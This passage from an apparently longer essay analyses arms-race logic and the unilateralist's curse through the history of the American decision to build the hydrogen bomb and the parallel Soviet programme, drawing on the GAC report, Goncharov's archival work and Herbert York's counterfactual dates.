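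These results show only that talk can prevent a race. The states can always ignore each other's messages, and in a second version of the arrangement they stay at peace only about half the time. Talk also doesn't help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other will do better by building.

Actions may matter more than announcements. In an experiment reported in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from people in a perceptual dilemma than from people in a prisoner's dilemma. When the other side kept to the status quo, both groups continued to compete.

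Governments may also be unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, suppose that nobody knows exactly how much military technology favours the attacker, so each state has to estimate whether building alone is better for it than mutual restraint. A state builds if it estimates that building alone is better, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that estimates mutual restraint to be only slightly better, as in a stag hunt, also builds because it worries that its rival's estimate favours building. A state whose estimate favours restraint slightly more has to worry about that state, and so on. Both end up building even when each is privately certain that they are in a stag hunt, provided that each would show restraint only if it thought its rival was somewhat more likely than not to do the same. In many of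 these cases, talking does not help at all. Baliga and Sjöström's more hopeful result therefore applies best where the states understand the weapon and are unsure only of each other's wishes.

States would still have some reason to arm even if they knew more about what their rivals want. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* describes a feedback that can occur even when no state doubts another's motives. Arming to deter an attack is expensive, which makes the status quo less attractive to the state paying for it. That gives other states another reason to worry, and it limits how far they can all agree to reduce their arms.

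### When any one of many could build

A technology can also arrive without a race, simply because enough people are able to make it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each judges separately whether some step would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it alone. Even if the step is harmful and most of them see that, the most optimistic one may take it. The more agents there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

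If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If ten capable states each independently have a 10 per cent chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With twenty states, it is about 88 per cent.

If one of the ten states rules out the weapon, there is still a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will build it. This seems to support the official who says that somebody will build it anyway. But there is also a 39 per cent chance that nobody will, and a state that builds the weapon gives up that chance. Even if another state is likely to build it, going without is not necessarily worse than both states having it.

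The remedies also differ from those for a race. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that the agents share what they know, hold a vote, or each demand stronger evidence before acting alone. These measures would not restrain a state that builds for its own advantage. One of their examples shows how the two problems can combine. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb, and at first he told nobody because he thought the idea a threat to mankind. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, his disclosure started the British project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

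Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse often causes problems in practice. He points out that a single city could probably afford to cool the climate by putting sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries negotiate slowly and tediously about such things, and share their estimates in the process. He thinks the curse matters most where institutions have had no practice, as with new technologies and very rare disasters. Dangerous new weapons often involve both.

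States do not decide independently, although the 65 per cent figure assumes they do. They negotiate, read the same scientific papers and belong to the same treaties. If a ban has a 50 per cent chance of holding, and each state's chance of building is zero if it holds and 20 per cent if it doesn't, each state is still 10 per cent likely to build overall, but the chance that at least one does falls to about 45 per cent. Dependence can also raise the figure. If ten allies always left the job to exactly one of them, each might be 10 per cent likely to build, but one certainly would.

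Rivalry creates the most important dependence, because many states would build only in response to another state. For example, suppose only two of the ten might start a programme unprovoked, each with a 5 per cent chance, and the other nine would follow whichever went first. Each of the ten would then have about a 10 per cent chance of ending up with the weapon. The chance that at least one builds would also be about 10 per cent, because either all of them would build or none would. If one of the two possible starters kept a promise never to go first, it would halve the risk for everybody.

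## Why did the United States decide to build the hydrogen bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American plane soon picked up its radioactive debris over the North Pacific. Until then the United States had done little about the hydrogen bomb. According to Galison and Bernstein, only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in all. Six days before the Soviet test, Edward Teller listed subjects for a weapons meeting at Los Alamos and put the hydrogen bomb last. Five months later, President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

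The Soviet test came about three years sooner than Los Alamos had assumed. It did not show whether the Soviets were also working on a hydrogen bomb, so the Americans who now campaigned for one had to guess. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of atomic weapons, proposed an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Five days later the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had lunch with Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and told him that the Soviets might already be ahead. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Kapitza was a leading authority on the light elements, and reasoned that a country that would struggle to match America's output of ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to build something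 bigger. Their reasoning about motives was sensible, but it did not show that a Soviet programme existed.

John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told his staff that American ignorance of Soviet work was "so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any timetable for it. He wanted the laboratory to go as fast as its resources allowed. A government that treats such ignorance as a reason to build will hurry whatever its rival is doing.

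### A weapon without a design

The Super was meant to use the heat of an ordinary atomic bomb to start a fusion reaction in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what a plane could carry. A bomb delivered by ship would not have even that limit. The commissioners expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb and to obliterate 100 square miles or more.

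Nobody knew how to ignite a hydrogen bomb. Its deuterium fuel would have to reach hundreds of millions of degrees, and by early 1944 physicists at Los Alamos feared that it would lose heat too quickly to reach that temperature. Mixing in tritium, another form of hydrogen, would lower the temperature required. But tritium had to be made in reactors, using neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium for atomic bombs. Robert Serber, the leading theorist at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, was already convinced that the existing design would never work. Robert Oppenheimer wrote on 21 October 1949 that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could deliver it except by ox cart.

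The commission put the matter to its General Advisory Committee (GAC), a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, asking whether the country would use a Super if it had one, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written that he deplored the prospect of a large effort but could not conclude that the country should not make one.

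### What the scientists advised

The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that no member was willing to endorse a high-priority effort to develop the Super, although they gave an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They believed only a full test would show whether a given design worked, and they warned that many tests might be necessary.

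They opposed the Super but wanted a larger stock of atomic weapons, and their case against the Super depended on that stock. They asked the commission to study ways of making more uranium and plutonium, and to step up work on atomic weapons for battlefield use. They also strongly favoured work on the boosted atomic bomb, if tests planned for 1951 went well.

All eight hoped the world could avoid the Super, and all thought it wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce it. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build one. They argued that by refusing it, the United States could set an example and put some limit on the totality of war.

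Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members, condemned the weapon at least as harshly but attached a condition. They wanted Truman to declare that starting such a programme was ethically wrong and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons.

The majority also answered the argument that the Soviets might succeed in building a Super. They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within ten years, and wrote that an American programme would "not prove a deterrent to them". If the Soviets ever used a Super, America's large stock of atomic bombs would allow "comparably effective" reprisals. The majority thus rejected the premise that the United States would be worse off if only the Soviets had the weapon than if both countries had it. Their reasoning did not depend on Soviet restraint, so their advice could have been right even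 if they were quite wrong about Soviet plans.

Oppenheimer may have been more hopeful in private. Alvarez testified in 1954 that Oppenheimer told him over lunch during the meeting that the Soviets would build the bomb if the Americans did, but not otherwise. If so, Oppenheimer rejected the premise that the rival will build the weapon anyway. The majority did not put such a strong prediction in writing.

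Fermi and Rabi instead disputed that an agreement would be impossible to check. They thought the United States could very probably detect the test that another country would need, even without inspections. This was plausible, since the Americans had just detected an atomic test by collecting debris from the air. But a test would reveal a programme only when it was close to success. The commissioners estimated that the weapon would take at least three years to develop, so a country that cheated could have gained a lead of about that length.

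Fermi and Rabi answered that the United States could retaliate adequately with atomic bombs in the meantime. But if atomic bombs were an adequate reply to a Soviet Super, it is unclear why a broken Soviet pledge would require the United States to build its own. Galison and Bernstein rightly complain that neither group explained its thinking on this. One possible reason for the condition is that, unlike an unconditional renunciation, it would have given the Soviets something to lose by cheating.

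### How often they changed their minds

The scientists had only just formed these views. On 21 October, nine days before he signed the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Fermi and Rabi spoke in favour of going ahead on the Saturday of the meeting, then signed their statement against it the next day.

Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947. Lawrence joined them in opposing it on moral grounds in 1945, but became one of its most energetic promoters after the Soviet test. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, seriously considered going back there to work on it, but decided against it after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf. They agreed that even a victory won with such bombs would not leave a world they wanted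 to preserve.

Galison and Bernstein use these reversals to dispute the familiar story of two fixed camps, with Teller and Lawrence on one side and Oppenheimer and Conant on the other. Lawrence changed his mind because of what the Soviets had done. Oppenheimer later attributed his own change to the influence of Conant, who objected to the weapon on moral grounds. In terms of the four premises, Conant had persuaded Oppenheimer that having the weapon was worse than he had thought, not that the Soviets were less likely to build it.

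### The case for building

Teller wrote to colleagues in October that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless." According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapon's advocates thought the Soviets would eventually succeed, so forgoing it meant choosing to become a second-class power at best and surrendering at worst. The chemist Harold Urey warned that if only the Soviets had the bomb, they would probably tell the United States to give in or face the consequences.

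The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, responded to the GAC's claim that atomic bombs were enough. On 23 November they wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. In January they added that the bomb could deter war, be used in an attack or in retaliation, and reassure allies and the American public. Finding out whether one could be built would cost $100–200 million, which they thought the country could easily afford. They denied any intention of destroying large cities as an end in itself, and thought that in war it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another".

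The military was less sure what the weapon was for. At the GAC meeting in October, General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, said its chief value was psychological. Robert LeBaron, who handled the Pentagon's dealings with the commission, admitted in November that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it, but he expected people to think of uses once it existed. Reassuring allies was still a serious argument for building it. If they lost heart because the Soviets had a bigger bomb, the United States would be worse off even if atomic bombs could do the same damage. But the GAC majority thought that having the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States, and neither side had much evidence.

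McMahon made the best reply to the moral objection. In a letter to Truman, he asked how scorching 1,000 square miles with one Super differed from destroying the same area with 143 atomic bombs. He also pointed to wartime raids on Hamburg and Tokyo that, by his figures, had killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the GAC, granted that there might be no moral line between the two weapons, but answered that if the country's moral position was already bad, the country should improve it rather than make it worse.

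McMahon's comparison also supports his opponents' case, because it implies that the United States could already do such damage without a Super. DuBridge did the calculation in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. Real targets are smaller than the area a Super would destroy, so he thought thirty atomic bombs would do the same job. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced material for four more. After allowing for other costs, he judged the Super only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed. This was a rough estimate for a weapon with no design, but none of the advocates' arguments above answers it directly. They were mostly worried about a Soviet monopoly, and less about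 cost.

The advocates also rejected restraint without inspection. Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's research board, told Truman that the Soviets could not be trusted. Strauss wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. This distrust is a strong objection to the majority's hope of leading by example, but a weaker one to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because they planned to watch for Soviet tests rather than rely on Soviet goodwill.

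### The commissioners divide

The commissioners gave Truman their own advice in November, in a memorandum that Lilienthal (1949) sent as *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. They agreed on most of the facts. They too put the chance of success at better than even. They thought the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as quickly as the Americans could, a less hopeful view than the GAC majority's. They also thought that delivery by ship might make the United States more vulnerable to the weapon than the Soviet Union was, and that building Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956.

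The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two. David Lilienthal, the chairman, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. Lilienthal thought Americans already placed too much faith in atomic bombs as a cheap answer to their military problems, and that the hydrogen bomb would make that mistake worse. Smyth doubted that it would give the United States a military advantage, even if the Soviets had one. He added that a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He wanted new talks on international control, and an early review of the decision if the talks failed.

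Gordon Dean and Strauss were the minority. Dean argued that a public renunciation would give the Soviets a potential monopoly, shake Western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin. But he and Strauss recommended secretly approaching Moscow about controlling such weapons before the United States built one. If the approach failed or could not be made soon, they wanted the United States to go ahead, provided that the military agreed. Their formal advice was therefore closer to Fermi and Rabi's than one would expect from the vote.

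Strauss and Smyth also debated the matter on a single sheet of paper. Strauss asked whether it was reasonable to presume that the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try, and Smyth wrote "yes" to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could risk not having the weapon, and Smyth wrote "I don't know". The two men thus agreed about the Soviets but still disagreed about what to do. Strauss did not ask whether the Soviets would build the weapon if the Americans held back.

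### The thirty-first of January

The public knew nothing of this until mid-November, when a senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television. On 18 November the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the Super in public. He asked three men to advise him: Lilienthal, who opposed the weapon; Defence Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose view would probably decide the matter.

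Acheson listened to both sides. Gordon Arneson, his adviser on atomic matters, told an interviewer for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Acheson heard Oppenheimer out for an hour and a half but could not follow his argument. Afterwards Acheson asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" Arneson had spent two years at the United Nations, where Soviet diplomats rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. He concluded that no agreement had ever been possible, because the Soviets would not let inspectors in. But Fermi and Rabi's pledge required no inspectors, so the failure of those talks was weak evidence that the pledge would fail.

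The three men met on 22 December but did not meet again for more than a month, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. Meanwhile, the opposition weakened. On 27 January, Smyth hinted to the Joint Committee that he might now support the weapon, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were.

Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met for the last time on 31 January 1950. Arneson, who had drafted the paper they were considering, was also in the room. The paper recommended work on the bomb up to the stage of a test, and a review of the country's aims and strategy. Lilienthal wanted the review to come before the decision. By Arneson's account, Acheson thought a review was a good idea but did not believe they had time to wait for one. Lilienthal recorded Johnson's view that "the heat was on in the Congress and every hour counted". Lilienthal argued passionately against the weapon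 but reluctantly joined the recommendation.

Johnson already had an appointment with the president, so the three went over to the White House. Arneson said that Truman asked one question: "Can the Russians do this?" They all said yes. Truman replied that they would go ahead, and cut Lilienthal off when he tried to argue. Arneson told this story decades later and probably had it second-hand, since he spoke of the others going over without saying that he went with them. The meeting was certainly short, since Galison and Bernstein put it at seven minutes.

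Truman's announcement was modest. In the Truman Library's text of his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic ...", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The next morning, the *New York Times* reported that he had ordered the hydrogen bomb built, according to an essay in the New York Review of Books.

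The headline went further than the official decision, which was to find out whether the weapon was feasible. Acheson had wanted the paper to recommend explicitly that Truman put off any decision on producing hydrogen bombs, but he dropped this when Johnson objected. The difference was small in practice, because if the GAC was right that only a full test could settle whether a Super worked, finding out meant building one. Foster, the acting secretary of defence, later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had ordered work on the means of delivery to start at the same time. The strategic review that Lilienthal had wanted done first became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which reached Truman in April. Truman had already secretly ordered an all-out programme in early March.

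### Fear of the Soviets and pressure at home

Fear of the Soviet Union started the process. The government had been content with a tiny hydrogen bomb programme for years, but the programme became a national controversy within weeks of the Soviet atomic test. The technology had not changed to a comparable degree. The Americans had learned that their rival had an atomic bomb, and they took this as a sign that it would soon have a hydrogen bomb as well.

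Congress, the press and the military also pressed Truman to build the bomb. McMahon warned him in January that at least one Democrat on McMahon's committee would "sound off on the floor" unless the president endorsed the project. Senior senators from both parties publicly urged Truman to approve it. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour and 18 per cent against, although about half of those asked would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

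Truman may not have needed persuading. Arneson believed that he had made up his mind before his advisers did. When Senator McMahon sent a 5,000-word letter, Truman told Acheson that McMahon would hear the decision after they had made it. Truman also said that the Joint Chiefs' January paper "made a lot of sense". Galison and Bernstein call his decision "virtually inevitable", citing his own inclinations, his concern about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson. They mean that Truman was almost certain to approve the bomb, which does not show that it would have been built regardless of what any one state chose.

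Domestic pressure probably affected the speed of the decision more than its direction. In November the commissioners told Truman that he needed to act early because the Joint Committee was about to take up the matter. In January, Acheson and Johnson both treated the lack of time as a reason not to wait for a review. The haste ruled out proposals that might have tested the case for building. Truman did not make the secret approach to Moscow that Dean and Strauss had advised, and he did not propose Fermi and Rabi's pledge. If he had, the Soviets might well have refused or cheated, but the Americans would have had some evidence for their view that no agreement was possible.

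Fear of the rival and pressure at home are also hard to separate, because much of the pressure came from people who feared the Soviets. But the pressure could make falling behind politically disastrous for leaders even if the country remained safe. Even if Truman had believed the GAC's claim that atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet Super, he would still have had to defend that view after a Soviet test, before a Congress that had urged him to build. Acheson was already under attack for "losing" China, where the Communists had taken power in October 1949.

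A spy case that broke the same week is one test of how much politics mattered. On 27 January officials in Washington learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, had confessed to spying for the Soviets. According to an account on the Oxford University Press blog, Truman knew the news would soon be public and that many people would think it explained the Soviet bomb. Arneson insisted that everyone at the meeting on 31 January had the case in mind, but that it made no difference because they had been moving towards the decision for weeks. The case probably mattered more afterwards. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations definitely influenced the March order for an all-out programme.

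Arneson later gave a broader reason for the decision, telling Niel Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that he and his State Department colleagues had seen no real choice. If the United States had not built the weapon, he said, the Russians certainly would have, and so would the British, the French and perhaps even Pakistan. He was speaking forty years afterwards, when several of those countries had nuclear weapons. In January 1950 the only rival that mattered was the Soviet Union, and if Arneson's story is right, Truman asked only whether the Soviets could build the bomb. Nobody in the room could have told him whether they would build it if the United States did not.

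## Would the Soviet Union have built the hydrogen bomb anyway?

Truman's advisers were guessing about Soviet plans because, as Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had no information about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb until the Soviets tested one in August 1953. Much more is known now, largely thanks to German Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet weapons programme in the 1950s and later wrote its history from papers in the Russian Presidential Archive. Foreign scholars cannot use that archive, so they have to trust his selection of documents. He was also proud of the programme, which may bias his claims about who was ahead, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how closely it followed the Americans.

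### News from America and ideas from Soviet physicists

Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces the first official Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb to intelligence reports on American work, which began to arrive in 1945. By September, Soviet spies had a fairly concrete description of the Super, the American hydrogen bomb design. That month the physicist Yakov Frenkel, who knew nothing of these reports, suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, that the heat of an atomic bomb could fuse light nuclei. So Kurchatov would have learned of the basic idea even without the spies.

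The Soviet government did little about the hydrogen bomb at first. In November 1945 a Soviet visitor asked the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about a superbomb, and Bohr called a bomb made of some new substance "unreal". Goncharov thinks this answer did not convince the project's directors, but helped persuade them to concentrate on the atomic bomb. In December the theorist Yakov Zel'dovich presented a report on the hydrogen bomb, and officials approved only some measurements of nuclear reactions. A small group under Zel'dovich began to study the theory in June 1946.

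Soviet leaders took the hydrogen bomb more seriously after 13 March 1948, when Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed account of the Super, the American hydrogen bomb design, as it stood in 1946. Stalin had a translation within six weeks. He and his colleagues read it as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, although hardly anyone in the United States was working on the weapon at the time. On 10 June the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered scientists to find out by the following June whether such a bomb was feasible, but did not yet order them to build one.

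The same day's orders gave a Moscow physics institute 48 hours to set up a second group of theorists under Igor Tamm, which included the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov. Tamm's group had no access to the spies' reports. Its task was to check Zel'dovich's calculations for the "Tube", the Soviet version of the Super, but within a few months Sakharov had thought of a different bomb. He called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry, because it alternated layers of fusion fuel and uranium. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg proposed using a solid compound of lithium and deuterium as the fuel. Teller had already thought of a similar layered bomb, the Alarm Clock, but Goncharov concludes that Sakharov reached the idea independently.

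What the physicists worked out is not always easy to separate from what the spies supplied. In March 1949 Tamm's group needed figures on how readily deuterium fuses with tritium. Officials refused to let Tamm see the intelligence documents, but on 27 April they sent the figures without naming the source. An American journal had published similar figures twelve days earlier.

In June 1949 scientists at KB-11, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, agreed on a research plan for two hydrogen bomb designs, the Sloika and the Tube. Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the atomic project, then put off any new decision for more than seven months, until Truman's announcement on 31 January 1950. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that the committee in charge of the Soviet project discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement. On 26 February the Council of Ministers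 ordered work on building both designs. The order called for a Sloika with the power of a million tons of TNT (a megaton), weighing no more than five tons, by 1954.

The timing is strong evidence that Truman's announcement prompted the order, but weaker evidence that the order depended on it. Goncharov does not explain why Beria waited, but one possible reason is that the Soviet Union did not test its first atomic bomb until the end of August 1949. KB-11 had assigned more theorists to the hydrogen bomb in December, two months before Truman spoke, and a research plan already existed. Truman probably brought forward a decision that Soviet leaders would have faced fairly soon anyway.

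A discussion at KB-11 that July suggests that Soviet scientists had reasons of their own for wanting a hydrogen bomb. They considered an ordinary atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons, which seemed fully competitive with the Sloika and which they thought they could develop quickly. They developed it, but decided that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, because only a hydrogen bomb would show that they could harness the energy of light elements and open the way to almost unlimited power. This argument did not depend on American actions. But the scientists made it after the government had told them to build the weapon, so we can't infer from it what the government would have done unprompted.

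### From the Sloika to a bomb without limits

The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons. Its design came from Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had realised in 1951 that the radiation from an atomic bomb could compress fusion fuel placed some distance away. This two-stage arrangement allowed a bomb of almost any size.

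Beria reacted a month later but seems to have misunderstood what had happened. He told Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently tested devices of the Sloika type, and that the scientists must make every effort to finish their own. The Soviets tested the Sloika on 12 August 1953, and it yielded about 400 kilotons, some twenty times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. An aircraft could carry it, unlike Mike, which weighed about 80 tons.

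In November 1953 the Soviet government still ordered a larger Sloika rather than a new kind of bomb. Sakharov had rashly promised the larger Sloika, and it turned out to be a detour. Around the turn of the year the physicists gave up on the Tube after showing that it could not work. On 14 January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov outlined a two-stage bomb, but they expected hot gases from the atomic bomb to do the compressing. Only in March and April did the group realize that radiation could do it. Sakharov later called this the "Third Idea", the first two being the Sloika's layers and Ginzburg's fuel. The Soviets tested the resulting bomb on 22 November 1955. It released 1.6 megatons, after its designers had halved its power to protect people living nearby.

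Goncharov credits the Third Idea partly to another American test, the 15-megaton Bravo explosion of 1 March 1954. He writes that reports of it convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed. Since neither the Tube nor a larger Sloika could explain such power, only a two-stage bomb was left. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, a Scientific American article by a biographer of Sakharov, objects that there is no evidence anyone in the Soviet project noticed in 1954 that Bravo was too powerful for those designs. It suggests that Sakharov found the answer himself, and that Zel'dovich then recognised it from the papers Fuchs had supplied in 1948. Those papers described compression by radiation in the device meant to ignite the Super, but Soviet physicists had set that version aside as too complicated.

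The least convincing explanation is that an unknown spy passed on the American secret in 1954. Wellerstein and Geist, in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017), found that Soviet scientists remained unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle even after designing their own two-stage bomb. They add that if a spy had supplied the secret, the security services would have had every reason to claim the credit once Sakharov became a dissident.

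### York's alternative worlds

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken his scientists' advice and given up the Super. In his scenario, the United States keeps improving its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union still tests the Sloika in August 1953, as it really did. The Americans detect the test, see that it is partly thermonuclear and begin a crash programme. York does not count the Sloika as a "superbomb", a term he reserves for true two-stage weapons.

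| | First Soviet superbomb | First American superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1955 | November 1952 |
| York's most probable world | 1957 or 1958 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| York's worst plausible world | November 1955 | September 1955 to April 1956 |

He arrives at April 1956 by assuming the Americans would have needed as long after the Sloika test as they actually took after Truman's decision. He thinks they would probably have been quicker, because they would have had better computers, more political support and experience from boosted atomic bombs. In the scenario he considers most probable, the United States does not hold its 1952 and 1954 tests. Without them, he argues, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed, and would have taken some years longer to find it.

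Even the worst case did not worry him. In that case, the two countries would have reached the superbomb within months of each other, but building a large stock of weapons takes several years after a first test, and the United States could produce more. It would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, which Hans Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the Super and which the United States did test in November 1952. By DuBridge's two-thirds rule, the Soviet bomb of 1955, at the yield tested, would have destroyed only about twice as large an area as the 500-kiloton bomb.

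York assumes that the Soviets would have built the hydrogen bomb anyway, and argues that the United States could still have safely waited to see what happened. His case therefore bears mainly on the premise that a state is worse off when only its rival has the weapon than when both have it.

Evidence that came out after York wrote in 1975 gives reasons to move his dates both earlier and later. He assumed that the Soviet programme would have run unchanged until August 1953, but the order to build the Sloika followed Truman's announcement. If the United States had announced that it was holding back, the Sloika and everything that depended on it might have come later.

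York's case for a long delay between the Sloika and the Soviet superbomb is harder to defend. He treated the Sloika as a step the Americans had bypassed, but Wellerstein and Geist argue that it helped lead Soviet scientists to the two-stage bomb. Its main weakness was that ordinary explosives could not compress the layers enough, so the obvious next step was to look for something that could. The sketch from January 1954 shows an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a Sloika at the other. Sakharov had mentioned using an extra atomic charge to compress the layers as early as January 1949, and according to Goncharov, the search for a way to do this began in 1952, before Mike.

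But the Soviet theorists still had to find the answer. Sakharov left the idea alone for five years, and Goncharov describes the theorists as gloomy about it even in January 1954. If Bravo gave them the confidence to persist, they would have taken longer without it. Wellerstein and Geist only infer the Sloika's role from incomplete records. A Soviet superbomb in 1956 or 1957 seems at least as likely as York's estimate of 1957 or 1958, provided that the Sloika was on time.

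York's American dates are uncertain too. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, quote a secret 1952 history in which Bethe wrote that the Teller–Ulam design "came about by a series of accidents". One of these was the choice of mechanism for a 1951 test called George. York himself describes George as a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb, so a more restrained United States might never have held the test. If Bethe was right, the American hydrogen bomb could have come well after April 1956.

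Teller denied that the discovery was an accident, and his view gets some support from the fact that Soviet scientists reached the same principle by another route. But if any good team would have made the discovery in time, the Soviets would have made it without much help. York's most probable scenario depends on the Americans finding the design quickly after 1953 and the Soviets finding it slowly. American computers and factories might justify assuming some difference in speed, but probably not one York could estimate to within a year.

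### What the fallout could have taught

York suspected, as Oppenheimer had feared, that the Soviets had learned something from Mike's radioactive debris, which drifted round the world. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the debris could "definitely" have helped. Mike's neutrons were so dense that they turned uranium into elements nobody had seen before, and a skilled analyst could infer from these products that something had squeezed the fuel very hard. Bethe thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about what the Soviets would have needed to use this clue, but admitted he could not prove they had used it.

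De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, doubts that signs of compression in the fallout would have been enough. Physicists could work out for themselves that the fuel needed compressing. To learn how to compress it, they would have had to notice signs that the atomic bomb was separate from the fusion fuel. Sakharov knew that compression mattered without evidence from American fallout, because the Sloika already depended on it.

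The Soviets also seem to have collected far too little radioactive dust from Mike. In the top-secret report *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) describe their work of March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive study of radioactive dust in the Soviet Union. Their only sample from Mike, collected in March 1953, had an activity of about 0.5 microcuries, and they estimated that a thorough analysis of the isotopes needed about 50. Uranium-237, one of the most useful signs of a fusion explosion, has a half-life of about a week, so practically none of Mike's could have been left by the time the sample was collected.

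They did much better with the 1954 tests, flying filters a total of 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China. But their aircraft found no increase in radioactivity over Soviet territory until 20 March, and they usually analysed the dust about 20 days after an explosion. This leaves very little time for Bravo's fallout to have inspired an idea that came in March or April. They were also trying to answer fairly basic questions, such as whether the bomb was thermonuclear and what materials it contained.

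Carson Mark, who led the theorists at Los Alamos after the war, also doubted that the Soviets could have deduced Mike's construction from its debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Holloway concludes from Goncharov's work that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test. But good samples of fallout can reveal a design. Bethe said British scientists had told him they got the idea from the Soviet bomb of 1955, after the Americans gave them some of its debris. For the Soviets, news that the Americans had succeeded probably mattered more than any debris they collected.

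### Would Stalin have answered restraint with restraint?

Sakharov thought the Soviet Union would have built the hydrogen bomb anyway. In his *Memoirs*, written mostly in the 1980s, he argued that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. If the Americans had held back, he thought, the Soviet leaders would have seen this as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have tried to take advantage of it.

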